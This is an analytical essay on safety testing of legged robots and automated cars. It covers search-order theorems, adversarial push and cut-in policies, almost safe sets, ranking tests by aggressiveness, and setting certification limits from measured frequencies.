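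They suggest that as robots become more complex, testing will come closer to the premise that every behaviour is equally likely. That seems doubtful, because complexity makes a robot's weaknesses harder to guess but doesn't make all its behaviours equally likely.

Even a little knowledge about the robots can make one search order better than another. Suppose a robot that falls after one push also falls after every harder one. Only four of the eight robots in the table fit this rule, and three of them can fall. For those three, starting with the hardest push finds a fall on the first push, while starting with the gentlest takes two pushes on average. The advantage remains even if the rule has exceptions. If the rule were guaranteed for only nine in ten of the robots that can fall, and the tenth were equally likely to be any of the seven in the table that can fall, the average would be 1.06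 pushes starting with the hardest and 1.96 starting with the gentlest.

### The usual criticism, and what survives it

Later work on optimisation showed exactly when the no-free-lunch result holds. A set of pass-fail patterns is *closed under permutation* if shuffling any pattern's results among the tests always gives a pattern that is also in the set. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), all search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well over a set if and only if it is closed under permutation. The set of all eight robots is closed. The set of four that obey the rule about harder pushes is not, because it includes the robot that falls only at 30 newtons but not the one that falls only at 10.

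Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that closed sets are a negligible share of all possible sets. With three tests, 15 of the 255 sets of robots are closed. With ten tests, 2,047 of roughly 10³⁰⁸ are closed. These counts don't by themselves show that the theorem fails to apply to real robots, because the robots on the market are not a randomly chosen set. A better reason to expect the theorem not to apply is that similar pushes usually have similar effects, and shuffling the results would destroy that pattern. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* also argues that practical problems are unlikely to form closed sets.

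The Cassie tests allow a rough estimate of how useful this pattern is. The force could take 81 values along the direction of travel and 41 sideways, giving 3,321 combinations. Suppose 25 of them topple the robot.

| Where the 25 dangerous combinations are | Search | Average tests to the first fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, with every arrangement equally likely | Any order | 128 |
| Together in a 5-by-5 block | Every fifth value in each direction | About 60 |
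| Together in a 5-by-5 block | Every value, row by row | About 1,500 |

The widely spaced search works well because dangerous pushes lie close together. It always hits a block of them within 128 tests.

The first row shows the part of the theorem that still holds despite the criticism. Even though the tester knows exactly how many combinations are dangerous, no order of testing them is better than another. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that knowing how many untested points have each value doesn't help while every arrangement of those values remains equally likely. Only information about *where* failures tend to occur can make a search faster. A claim that one search method beats another should therefore describe the systems on which it did so. Weng and colleagues make this point about a study whose method forced the Apollo self-driving software into a collision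 in fewer runs than adaptive stress testing. The result may be correct for Apollo, but it doesn't establish that the method is faster on other systems.

### Why random sampling still gives a guarantee

The theorem may seem to contradict the zero-failure bound, because all methods are equal under the theorem, but the bound provides a guarantee only for random sampling. Under the bound, 299 passes in a row rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

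The theorem averages over all robots, while the bound holds for each one. Suppose a robot falls only when pushed hard from the right, and such pushes make up 1 per cent of the possible tests. A tester who draws tests at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding the weakness within 299 runs, wherever that 1 per cent lies. A tester who works through a fixed list, starting with pushes from the left, might make a thousand runs without a fall, though the same list might make a robot with the opposite weakness fall on the first run. Averaged over all robots, the two methods can be equally fast, but 299 passes from the list establish much less about this robot than 299 passes from random tests.

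The average over all conceivable robots also mostly reflects terrible ones. If half of all outcomes are falls, a typical conceivable robot falls in about half its tests, and its chance of passing 29 in a row is about one in 537 million. Nobody would submit such a robot for certification, and the average doesn't show how search methods compare on robots that rarely fall.

### Two controllers for Cassie

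Weng and colleagues looked for signs of the theorem's effect by pushing a simulated Cassie robot under two learned controllers. One used a neural network with a memory of earlier moments, trained by reinforcement learning, and the other came from an evolution strategy. Both were meant to bring the robot to a steady 0.4 m/s. For each speed and type of acceleration, they mapped which forces, up to 40 newtons forwards or backwards and 20 newtons to either side, the robot could withstand.

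The two controllers had different weak spots. If pushes are divided into four quarters by direction (forwards or backwards, and left or right), a search would find falls sooner by starting in one quarter for the first controller and in a neighbouring quarter for the second. The first controller's weakness was most marked when Cassie was walking slowly or backwards. The exact directions are uncertain because the study's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which side is left.

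This is good evidence against ranking pushes by danger once and using the same order for every controller. Both controllers ran on the same robot in the same simulator, and robots with different bodies could easily differ more. But it doesn't establish the theorem's conclusion that all search orders are equally good. On each controller, one starting point was clearly better than the other. A tester could also sample all four quarters briefly, then concentrate on the worst one, which would probably work reasonably well for both controllers.

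Starting with the strongest pushes is not a safe rule either. While slowing down at 0.2 m/s under the first controller, Cassie withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell after one of 10. Weng and colleagues suggest that a controller may react less stiffly to a small force than to a large one, but add that such cases are still rare with controllers this good.

Chance is another possible explanation, as it was for the blows to Digit. The mapping procedure removes a combination of state and force from the safe region after a single fall. It ends after 9,206 consecutive runs without a failure, but these are spread over hundreds of combinations, so each combination probably gets only about ten runs. A robot that falls after one push in twenty at both 10 and 20 newtons could therefore appear safe at one force and unsafe at the other. Repeating each push a few hundred times, which takes little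 computation in simulation, would show whether the difference is real.

### Reusing scenarios from one car on another

Carmakers have long built test catalogues from dangerous situations found in police reports and recorded drives. According to Weng and colleagues, this worked well for decades with simple functions such as lane keeping and emergency braking. *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) tests what happens when the driving software changes.

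They simulated an automated car moving into the lane behind another vehicle. Five quantities could vary, including the speeds of both cars and the moment of the lane change. A genetic algorithm, another evolutionary method, ran 400 simulations to find the one in which the car came closest to breaking a required safety distance, or broke it by the most. The experimenters did this for three versions of the same software:

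- **Version A** planned to stay half a second behind the other car, which was too close.
- **Version B** increased the gap to 1.2 seconds, and the search found no violation.
- **Version C** was version B with gentler speed control, which made it slow down too late.

They then ran each version's worst scenario on the other two. The table gives the smallest margin in metres, and a negative margin is a violation.

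| Scenario found for | Run on A | Run on B | Run on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Version B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Version C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

The scenarios found for B and C both miss the fault in A, even though A fell 14 metres short of the required distance in its own worst scenario. A has more than 20 metres to spare in the scenario found for C. But all three scenarios reveal the fault in C, so reusing scenarios sometimes works. A catalogue containing all three would have caught both faults. The experiment shows that a scenario can lose its value after a small change to the software, but not how often this happens.

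A reused scenario may also stop testing the intended behaviour. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts into too small a gap. After engineers make the software more cautious, the car may stay in its lane instead. It then passes the test, but nobody has checked whether it keeps its distance when it changes lanes.

Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021), in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*, go further and conclude that replaying recorded drives is no better than random testing, because a good test for a VW Beetle may not be good for a Ferrari. They argue that a tester needs some hypothesis about likely faults to justify preferring one test to another, and that without one, all tests of the same type are equivalent. Their argument comes from engineering practice but is close to the no-free-lunch argument.

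The claim that a reused scenario is no better than a random one is too strong for two versions of the same product. The scenario found for A produced a 3.1-metre violation in C, not far from the 4.2 metres in C's own worst case. Hauer and colleagues didn't report how often a random scenario would have done the same, so we can't tell from their results whether reuse is better than random choice. They accept reuse when an engineer can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed. Otherwise, they recommend keeping the type of scenario, with its ranges of speeds and distances, and searching those ranges again for each new version.

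### Do attacks on one legged robot work on another?

Shi and colleagues provide only indirect evidence in their study of ANYmal, because they trained a new opponent for each controller rather than running the same opponent against several unrelated controllers. Their retraining experiments show that an old attack is a poor test of a controller that has already trained against it, but leave open whether the attack would still work on a controller that has not.

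The attack did transfer in one case, from the simulated ANYmal to the physical one. Under the theorem, these are two different systems, and if every system were equally likely, success on one would give no information about the other. The attack carried over because the two shared a controller and much of their physics.

The search procedure also worked when Shi and colleagues attacked a classical controller on another make of four-legged robot. They trained a new opponent but kept the same disturbance limits and rewards. This fits the advice from the car tests to keep the ranges and search again.

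They used the same approach to compare three versions of a walking controller: one trained without random pushes, one trained with them, and one that they then retrained against an opponent. Each faced its own opponent, and the experimenters lowered the maximum force until the robot could withstand the attack. The third version withstood the strongest attacks. Such a comparison requires equally thorough searches, though it doesn't require an attack on one controller to work on another. If one controller's opponent learned badly, that controller would look stronger than it was.

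To test transfer directly, a laboratory would train an opponent against each of several controllers, run every opponent against every controller, and record the number of falls in a table like the one for the three car versions. It would also need to try random pushes of the same strength, because a controller that falls under an attack trained against another controller might have fallen under almost any attack of that strength.

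## How can one test be shown to be more aggressive than another?

If one test is more aggressive than another, a robot that passes the first should also pass the second, so a laboratory could skip the milder test. Weng and colleagues call this the transitive property and base their definition of aggressiveness on it. They compare tests that use different pushes or opponents by looking at which starting states remain safe under each one. Their impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such a ranking.

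### Why force and failure rate are poor measures

A harder push doesn't always have a worse result, as the tests of Digit and Cassie showed. The size of the disturbance is therefore an imperfect measure of a test's aggressiveness, although researchers often use it, for example by measuring how hard a simulated driver accelerates.

Faster disturbances aren't always harder to survive. In their 2022 legged-robot study, Weng and colleagues switched the simulated Cassie's speed command back and forth between the lowest and highest speeds it could follow. The robot fell at intermediate switching frequencies. It followed slow changes safely, and it was also safe when the command changed very quickly, because it kept its current speed. Moving the joystick back and forth too often could also make the physical Digit fall under its manufacturer's controller, though a firmware update appears to have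 fixed this.

Another weakness of the failure rate is that it doesn't show which starting states lead to failure. Suppose a robot falls from 40 of 100 equally likely starting states under test A, and from 15 under test B. Although A has the higher failure rate, five of those 15 could be states from which the robot passes A.

### What an almost safe set is

Let Φ be a set of states that contains no failures. The tester picks a starting state at random from Φ and runs the test. Φ is an *almost safe set* for that robot and that test if

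P(the run leaves Φ) ≤ ε.

A fall counts as leaving Φ, because Φ contains no failures, but a robot can also leave Φ without falling. For example, if Φ covers walking speeds up to 0.4 m/s, a push that speeds the robot up to 0.7 m/s takes it out of Φ even if it stays upright. If the only requirement were to stay upright, a robot that was about to fall when the recording ended would count as safe.

The idea comes from control theory. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, used only recorded runs to look for sets that a system almost never leaves. Their systems had no randomness and no opponent. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) applied a similar definition to automated cars. When a test draws its pushes from a fixed list and doesn't react to the robot,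 the probability of leaving the set is taken over both the choice of push and the starting state. Weng and colleagues call the result an almost *controlled* safe set.

The limit ε applies to a single run from a random start. It doesn't imply that the system would remain safe indefinitely with high probability, although *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) describes such a set that way. Suppose Φ has 100 states. The robot always falls from one of them, and a run from any of the other 99 ends in that state. Only one random start in 100 leads out of Φ during the first run, so Φ qualifies at ε = 1 per cent. But the robot is certain to fall by the end of a second run.

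Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a tester can't try every state. The practical version uses a grid instead. Each grid point represents all the states within a distance δ of it, with a separate δ for each quantity. For Cassie, δ was 0.1 m/s for walking speed. Slowing down, steady walking and speeding up each had their own grid points. Runs start from the grid points and must stay within δ of some point in the set. As δ shrinks towards zero, the grid version approaches the original definition.

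### How the set is found

The search begins with a candidate set that is usually much too large, and corrects it after each run:

1. Start with all the grid points in the operational state space.
2. Pick a point at random and run the test from there.
3. If the robot fails, remove the points on its path and any others that earlier runs have linked to them. Start the next runs near the removed points, where more failures are likely.
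4. If the robot stays safe but reaches states outside the candidate set, add them.
5. After any such change, reset the count of safe runs to zero. Stop when the count reaches ln β / ln(1 − ε), the zero-failure bound.

In the 2022 study, Weng and colleagues applied this method to a simulated Digit that changed speed on flat ground, followed a rapidly switching speed command or walked on slopes. A search took 619 runs on average, of which 342 were the final series of safe runs and 116 were runs in which the robot failed or could not reach the required starting state. Each run lasted at most ten seconds, so a search needed less than two hours of walking. Weng and colleagues consider such a search feasible on a physical robot with suitable equipment. It might be, but even several dozen falls could badly damage a humanoid.

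The search can also check a theoretical guarantee. Weng and colleagues used it on two simulated mobile robots whose controllers were supposed to prevent collisions within a region calculated in advance. The robots needed more room than calculated, especially when heading towards each other. The theory assumed continuous control, but the robots updated their commands only ten times a second.

### Ranking tests by what they leave

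Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the almost safe sets that two tests leave for the same robots. Test 1 is more aggressive than test 2 if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂,

meaning that every state in Φ₁ is also in Φ₂, and Φ₂ contains at least one more. If the two sets are identical, the tests are equally aggressive. The transitive property follows directly, apart from the small error that ε allows: a state that is safe under the harsher test is also safe under the milder one.

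Often, neither set contains the other. Here are three invented tests of one robot from four starting states.

| Starting state | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Walking slowly | Safe | Safe | Falls |
| Walking fast | Falls | Safe | Falls |
| Running | Falls | Falls | Safe |

Test A is more aggressive than test B, because standing and walking slowly are safe under both, while walking fast is safe only under B. Test C can't be ranked against either. It leaves fewer safe states than B, but running is safe under C and not under B. This kind of ranking is called a *partial order* because it leaves some pairs unranked. Two tests that leave different sets of safe states of the same size can never be ranked.

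The same method can compare robots. On sloping ground, the safe set of one Digit controller contained the whole safe set of another, so Weng and colleagues could call the first safer in that setting.

A more aggressive test leaves a smaller safe set, which means that the robot fails from more starting states and normally raises the failure rate. When Weng and colleagues ran two push tests on Cassie, the more aggressive one made it fall in 17 per cent of 1,000 runs, compared with 10 per cent for the other. Yet in discussing failure rates they write that a more aggressive test "implies lower-risk", which appears to be the wrong way round.

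Even the corrected statement is not always true. Suppose test 1 topples a robot from ten of 100 states, but only in a fifth of the runs from each. Test 2 topples it from only five of those states, but in every run. At a small enough ε, test 1 leaves the smaller set and so is more aggressive, yet its failure rate is 2 per cent and test 2's is 5 per cent. Aggressiveness in this sense measures where a test can cause failures, so a tester who wants to know how often it causes them also needs the failure rate.

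### A shortcut for comparing two tests

Finding both sets in full takes many runs, so Weng and colleagues propose finding only Φ₁, the set for the test that seems more aggressive. The tester then runs test 2 from random points in Φ₁, up to the number of runs the zero-failure bound requires. There are four possible outcomes.

| What happens under test 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The robot fails | Test 1 is not more aggressive |
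| The robot never fails and never leaves Φ₁ | Test 1 is at least as aggressive |
| The robot never fails, and the new states it reaches make up less than ε of the enlarged set | Test 1 is at least as aggressive |
| The robot never fails but reaches many new states | Undecided, so the tester finds Φ₂ in full and compares the sets |

The last outcome is most likely when the two tests are very different. A mild test may let the robot reach states that are safe under it but excluded from Φ₁ because the harsh test causes failures there. The shortcut then saves nothing, even though the answer may seem obvious.

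Weng and colleagues tried the method on the simulated Cassie, which used one of two learned controllers, chosen at random for each run. They compared two sets of pushes, each concentrated on different combinations of force and direction. They could not tell which set was more aggressive from the size of the forces alone, but the shortcut showed, at a stated confidence of 99.99 per cent, that the first set was at least as aggressive as the second.

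| ε | Runs with the shortcut | Runs to find the second set in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88 | 271 |
| 0.01 | 917 | 3,061 |
| 0.001 | 9,206 | 18,482 |

The shortcut halved the number of runs at the smallest ε and cut it by more than two-thirds at the other two values. These figures leave out the search for the first set, which both approaches need. If that search took about as many runs as the full search for the second set, the overall saving would be 25 to 35 per cent. The saving may also differ from robot to robot. In their 2025 study of repeatable measurements, Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from adaptive testing depend on the method and the problem.

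The first outcome relies too heavily on a single failure. A test can cause failures within its own almost safe set, because such a set may contain some risk. Suppose the robot fails in one run in 1,000 from Φ₁ under test 1, well within an ε of 1 per cent. Comparing test 1 with itself over 917 runs would give a 60 per cent chance of at least one failure. A tester using the shortcut would then conclude that the test was less aggressive than itself, or could not be ranked against itself. Running both tests from the same starting points and comparing the numbers of failures would avoid this mistake.

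The third outcome has a smaller problem. Passing the runs shows only that at most a fraction ε of the starts in Φ₁ are likely to lead to failure under test 2. The new states can make up almost another ε of the enlarged set, and all of them could be unsafe. The total unsafe fraction could therefore approach 2ε, but the published proof counts only the new states.

### Five ways to drive in front of a car

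In their second case study, Weng and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle on a straight, three-lane road and tested two versions of the car's driving software. The simpler version kept the car in its lane and could avoid a collision only by braking, while the other could also change lanes. The state consisted of the gap between the vehicles (up to 50 metres), their sideways offset and their two speeds (up to 25 m/s). A rear-end collision counted as failure.

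Five test policies controlled the lead vehicle. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs from random starts that ended in a collision.

| Test policy | What the lead vehicle does | Lane-changing car | Simpler car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Keeps its lane and speed | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Braking | Keeps its lane and brakes to a stop | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Hybrid | Brakes if it starts in the same lane; otherwise gets into position in the next lane, cuts in and brakes | 16.4% | 17.8% |
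| Predictive | Predicts the path of the car behind and moves into it | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Learned | Uses a neural network trained to cause rear-end collisions | 40.7% | 41.0% |

The learned policy is clearly the most aggressive by failure rate, but the almost safe sets show that it misses many failures that the other policies cause. For the lane-changing car, the hybrid policy caused failures in about 16 per cent of the state space. In 7 per cent of the space, the hybrid policy caused failures and the learned policy did not, so a tester who used only the learned policy would miss more than two-fifths of the hybrid policy's failures.

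In one example, the lead vehicle started in the next lane, 10 metres ahead of the car and travelling 15 m/s faster. The learned policy cut in and braked too early, so the car behind stopped in time. The hybrid policy stayed in its lane longer and caused a collision by timing its cut-in better. Neither its braking force nor its overall failure rate would show this difference in timing.

No two of the three strongest policies could be ranked against each other. For each pair, the next table shows how much of the state space each policy made unsafe that the other did not.

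| Pair of policies | Car | Only the first finds failures | Only the second finds failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, predictive | Lane-changing | 6.0% | 11.6% |
| Hybrid, learned | Lane-changing | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Predictive, learned | Lane-changing | 5.8% | 24.5% |
| Hybrid, predictive | Simpler | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Hybrid, learned | Simpler | 6.0% | 29.2% |
| Predictive, learned | Simpler | 5.3% | 25.2% |
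| Braking, learned | Simpler | 0.2% | 32.2% |

For the lane-changing car, seven of the ten pairs of policies could be ranked by aggressiveness. Steady driving was less aggressive than all the other policies, and braking was less aggressive than the remaining three. The study's text prints some of these set relations backwards, but its table of results supports this order. For the simpler car, only six pairs could be ranked, because plain braking caused failures in 0.2 per cent of the state space where the learned policy did not.

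The last result is weak evidence. The grid spacing was 5 metres for the gap, 3.7 metres for the sideways offset and 5 m/s for each speed. A regular grid with that spacing has 11 × 3 × 6 × 6 = 1,188 points, so 0.2 per cent is two or three points, and it is well below the study's ε of 1 per cent. The 7 per cent found by the hybrid policy is about 83 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

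Repeating the searches would show how much the sets vary, but Weng and colleagues report no repeats for the cars. In the 2022 legged-robot study, they repeated one kind of search five times on each of six combinations of robot and controller. The five sets were identical in every case at 99.9 per cent confidence, but at 99 per cent the overlap fell to 90 per cent in the worst case. There, a tenth of the points in each set were missing from at least one of the other four. With that much variation, two searches with the same test could produce sets that can't be ranked.

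They also applied the shortcut to the cars, testing for each of the 20 ordered pairs of policies whether the first was at least as aggressive as the second. The shortcut returned yes for ten pairs, after exactly 917 runs each. Four pairs required a full search, which took 2,398 runs on average, and for the other six the shortcut stopped at a collision. The ten yes results are hard to reconcile with the sets, which support a yes for at most seven pairs.

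Chance can't explain the difference, because about one in eight starts from the learned policy's safe set for the lane-changing car should lead to a collision under the hybrid policy, which makes 917 runs without one practically impossible. The 20 comparisons used a coarser grid, with 10 metres between gap values, and a random choice between the two cars for each run. Either change might have hidden differences between the policies, but the study doesn't list the result for each pair.

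### Coarse grids and missing dimensions

A coarse grid puts very different situations in the same box. In the car study, the box around a 10-metre gap with both vehicles at 15 m/s includes a car that is 5 metres behind the other and closing at 10 m/s, half a second from contact. It also includes a car that is 15 metres behind and falling further back. Runs that start only at the centre of the box don't establish that the first situation is safe. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022), which used the same method for cars following one another, acknowledges that fixing δ and ε gives up completeness to make the search practical.

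A finer grid quickly becomes too large. Halving the spacing in all four dimensions of the car study would increase the number of points from 1,188 to 12,705, and each further dimension would multiply that number again. Digit has 30 degrees of freedom, so even two positions and two speeds for each would give 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion.

Testers therefore describe a walking robot with only a few quantities, such as its average speed. Weng and colleagues assume that the other quantities, including floor friction and the phase of the step, follow an unknown but fixed distribution. If another laboratory's floor is more slippery, that assumption fails and the safe set may change. The laboratory could add friction to the grid, but the search would take longer.

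The number of runs the zero-failure bound requires doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which makes the shortcut attractive for complex robots. But the tester still has to find the first safe set, and searching the grid for it takes a lot of testing. The runs also cover the set more sparsely as dimensions are added. In the car study, the final 917 safe runs could not have started from all 1,188 points, so they can support a claim about the set as a whole but not a claim that every point in it is safe.

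### Which robots the ranking covers

A ranking of tests applies only to the robots used to produce it. The Cassie result covers two controllers, chosen with equal probability. They were most vulnerable to pushes from different but neighbouring quarters, so a test that concentrated on one quarter could be more aggressive for one controller and less aggressive for the other. When a search uses both controllers, a failure by either one removes a state, so the combined set is weak evidence about either controller alone.

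This limits the practical use of the transitive property. A manufacturer that wants to run only the harsher test on a new robot can't be sure that is enough, because the milder test may cause a failure that it never caused in the old robots. The only sure way to find out is to run it. There is some reason to skip the milder test if the ranking has held for many different robots, but very little if the ranking comes from two controllers.

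The ranking also depends on ε. Suppose a test draws from 1,000 equally likely pushes, five of which always topple the robot. If no other push does, 0.5 per cent of runs end in a fall, so at ε = 1 per cent every starting state can belong to the almost safe set. A second test that uses only those five pushes leaves no safe states. The second test is therefore more aggressive by the definition, although the first also includes those five pushes.

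This difference disappears at a smaller ε. Weng and colleagues argue that, as ε, β and δ approach zero, two tests leave the same safe set if they can take the same dangerous actions from each state, regardless of how often they take them. In their experiment with mobile robots, one test policy drove the second robot normally and the other made it chase the first robot. The chasing policy left a smaller safe set at larger values of ε, but the two sets were about the same size at ε = 0.001. A report that ranks two tests therefore has to state ε, because the tests might be equally aggressive at a smaller value.

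### Confidence after many revisions

The zero-failure bound assumes that the tester chooses a set first and then tests it once. The search for an almost safe set repeatedly revises the candidate and restarts the count, so an unsafe candidate has many chances to pass by luck. Weng and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the final runs start from random points rather than near earlier failures. Random starting points remove one source of bias, but they don't correct for the repeated attempts.

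In the Digit searches, the permitted chance of accepting an unsafe set was 0.1 per cent for each candidate. If each of the 116 unsuccessful runs produced a new candidate, the search tried about 117 candidates. The chance of accepting an unsafe one could then be as high as 117 × 0.1 per cent, about 12 per cent, and candidates created by adding states would raise that limit. The true chance is probably much lower, because most early candidates are too unsafe to pass 342 runs. But the stated 99.9 per cent confidence doesn't follow from the bound.

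Wang and Jungers dealt with a simpler form of this problem. They considered a series of sets, each inside the one before, and used the results to choose among them. At most 1/ε of these sets can be bad, because each bad one loses more than ε of the original space at the next step. The chance of choosing a bad set is therefore at most (1/ε)(1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives

N ≥ ln(εβ) / ln(1 − ε).

At the Digit settings, this raises the number of runs from 342 to 536. They also found a better selection rule, based on the longest time any sampled run took to leave the permitted region, which brings the number back to 342. Neither result transfers directly to walking robots, because both rely on nested sets and systems without randomness, and the candidate sets for Digit could grow as well as shrink.

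A more general solution is to require more evidence for later candidates. In *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) study procedures that test a design, revise it if it fails and test it again, with slightly more samples at each attempt to keep the overall confidence at the stated level. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) similarly adds up the chances of accepting a bad design over all the attempts.

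For an almost safe set, a tester could allow the kth candidate an error probability of 6β/(π²k²). These probabilities add up to at most β, however many candidates there are. At the Digit settings, the 117th candidate would then need about 840 safe runs in a row instead of 342.

It would take less work to let the search finish, fix the set and test it once more with 342 new runs. If the robot stays within the set every time, the original bound applies. If it doesn't, the tester can't revise the set and repeat the final check at the same confidence level, because that would bring back the original problem.

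## How aggressive should a certification test be?

A certification test should be about as severe as the worst treatment the robot is likely to face in its job, as long as a well-designed robot of that kind could survive it. A milder test gives little information about rare events, and a test that no robot could survive fails good and bad designs alike. Nobody has settled what counts as likely or survivable for robots that work near people. Regulators have tried to define these terms for automated vehicles, and the results depend heavily on the details.

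### Four tests of one robot

A hypothetical 35-kilogram humanoid works in a warehouse, where someone bumps into it about once every ten working hours. The table gives the impulse of the bumps, how common they are, and how often they topple the robot.

| Bump | Share of all bumps | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Light, up to 10 N·s | 98.999% | Never |
| Medium, 10 to 20 N·s | 0.9% | 1% of the time |
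| Hard, 20 to 30 N·s | 0.1% | 20% of the time |
| Two light bumps from opposite sides, half a second apart | 0.001% | Always |

Overall, the robot falls after 3 bumps in 10,000, or once in about 33,000 working hours. A tester who doesn't know these figures could choose between four designs:

- **Expected use:** 299 bumps drawn at random, each kind as often as it occurs in the warehouse.
- **Fixed severe push:** ten blows of 25 N·s from the left.
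- **Bounded search:** a program looks for any sequence of pushes that topples the robot, with no push above 10 N·s.
- **Unbounded adversary:** the same program with no limit on the pushes.

In each case, the robot passes only if it never falls.

| Design | Result for this robot | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | Passes 91% of the time | It falls after at most 1% of bumps in use (95% confidence) | Bumps in normal use topple it, probably more than once in 5,800 |
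| Fixed severe push | Passes 11% of the time | It falls after at most 26% of such blows (95% confidence) | It can't reliably withstand that blow |
| Bounded search | Fails if the program finds the double bump | This search found no weakness within the limit | At least one weakness exists, possibly a very rare one |
| Unbounded adversary | Always fails | Only that the search was poor | Almost nothing, because every robot fails |

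Only the expected-use test gives a result that applies directly to the warehouse, but about three-quarters of such tests would include no hard bump. A thousand of these humanoids, each working 2,000 hours a year, would together fall about 60 times a year. If they fell after 1 per cent of bumps, the highest rate that passes the test, they would fall about 2,000 times a year.

The fixed blow exposes the robot's main weakness, since hard bumps cause two-thirds of its falls. But to turn the result into a fall rate, the tester needs to know how common hard bumps are. If they were a hundred times rarer, the robot would fall about a third as often in use, but its test result would be the same.

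The bounded search can find the double bump, which a list of single pushes would miss. The developer should repair that weakness, but the double bump causes only one fall in thirty and occurs about once in a million working hours. The limit also affects which weakness the search finds. With a limit of 30 N·s, the search would soon topple the robot with one hard push and might never try two light ones.

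### Where recovery becomes impossible

An unbounded adversary can always push harder than any controller can withstand. The capture point, where a robot would have to step to come to rest, gives a rough estimate of how hard that is. A push that gives the robot a velocity v moves this point a distance d = v/ω beyond its foot, where ω = √(g/h) and h is again the height of the centre of mass.

During the T seconds that the robot needs to swing its other leg, d grows by a factor of e^(ωT). A step of length L then reduces it by L. However many steps the robot takes, it can recover only if

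d < L / (e^(ωT) − 1).

For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres high and whose steps are 0.6 metres long and take 0.3 seconds, the limit is 0.29 metres. This corresponds to a velocity of 1.08 m/s, or an impulse of 38 N·s for a 35-kilogram robot. If each step took 0.2 seconds, the impulse limit would be about 70 N·s.

The model leaves out the ankles, the arms and bending at the waist, all of which help a robot keep its balance. In *ADP*, the simulated G1 recovered from 99 N·s in most runs, though the disturbance was an instant change of velocity rather than a push on one part of its body. A laboratory should therefore base the upper limit on the best results from robots with similar bodies under the same kind of push, and use the formula as a check.

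### Setting the limit from measured frequencies

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, define a traffic situation as reasonably foreseeable if it occurs more often than a chosen rate, ε. They look for a range of conditions that satisfies

n · (1 − P) = ε,

where n is how many times an hour this type of situation occurs, and P is the share of cases within the range. Cases outside the range then occur ε times an hour.

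The researchers' data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times, for 63 hours in all. The car in front slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. For the range to leave out only one slowdown in ten hours (ε = 0.1), it has to include 99.5 per cent of them. The researchers calculated the hardest foreseeable braking in two ways.

| Method | Exceeded once in 10 hours | Exceeded once in 100 hours |
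|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve through all the data | 3.0 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| Extreme-value curve fitted to the hardest tenth of the data | 2.3 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

The choice of method matters almost as much as the choice of ε. With the same data and a rate of once in 100 hours, one method would require an automated car to cope with braking of 5.4 m/s² and the other with only 3.4 m/s². De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend roughly 1/ε hours of data, so 63 hours is too little for the right-hand column. They chose both rates only as illustrations and think a large fleet might need a much lower one.

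For the warehouse humanoid, a rate of once in 1,000 hours puts the limit at 10 N·s, and once in 10,000 hours puts it at 20 N·s. By the rule of thumb, setting the 20 N·s limit would take 10,000 hours of recordings, which five robots could collect in a year. That is far less work than proving a low fall rate by testing alone. The robots could estimate bumps from their own motion sensors, but their controllers also affect how they move after a bump, so the estimates would need to be calibrated against measured blows from a ram.

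The data must also match the robot's job. De Gelder and Op den Camp recorded one route in daylight and good weather, and warn against applying the results to very different conditions. Similarly, data on how trained warehouse staff bump into a robot would be a poor guide to what children do to one in a shop. People may also treat a robot differently once they are used to it.

Even with good data, what counts as foreseeable depends on how the tester defines a situation. Both pushes in the double bump are light, so it falls within a range that limits only the size of each push. But if the tester counts double bumps as a separate type of situation, this one is far too rare to be foreseeable at either rate.

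### Comparing the robot with a careful human

*UN Regulation No. 157* governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane. It requires that an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver could have avoided it, and the regulation uses simulated drivers as a guide to which collisions those are.

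De Gelder and Op den Camp built their own simulated driver, who takes 0.92 seconds to react on average and can brake at up to 6 m/s². This driver would crash about 8 times in 10,000 when the car in front brakes and 21 times in 10,000 when another car cuts in. They also tested individual situations, counting a crash as preventable if the driver avoided it at least half the time. If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² and loses 85 per cent of its speed, a crash is preventable at an initial speed of 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s.

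These calculations support different pass marks. An automated car might have to crash less often than the driver on average, or avoid every crash that the driver could avoid. Under the average rule, a car could pass despite crashing in situations that an attentive person would handle easily, and De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether the public would accept that. The stricter rule would fail such a car, but it could delay cars that would reduce the total number of crashes.

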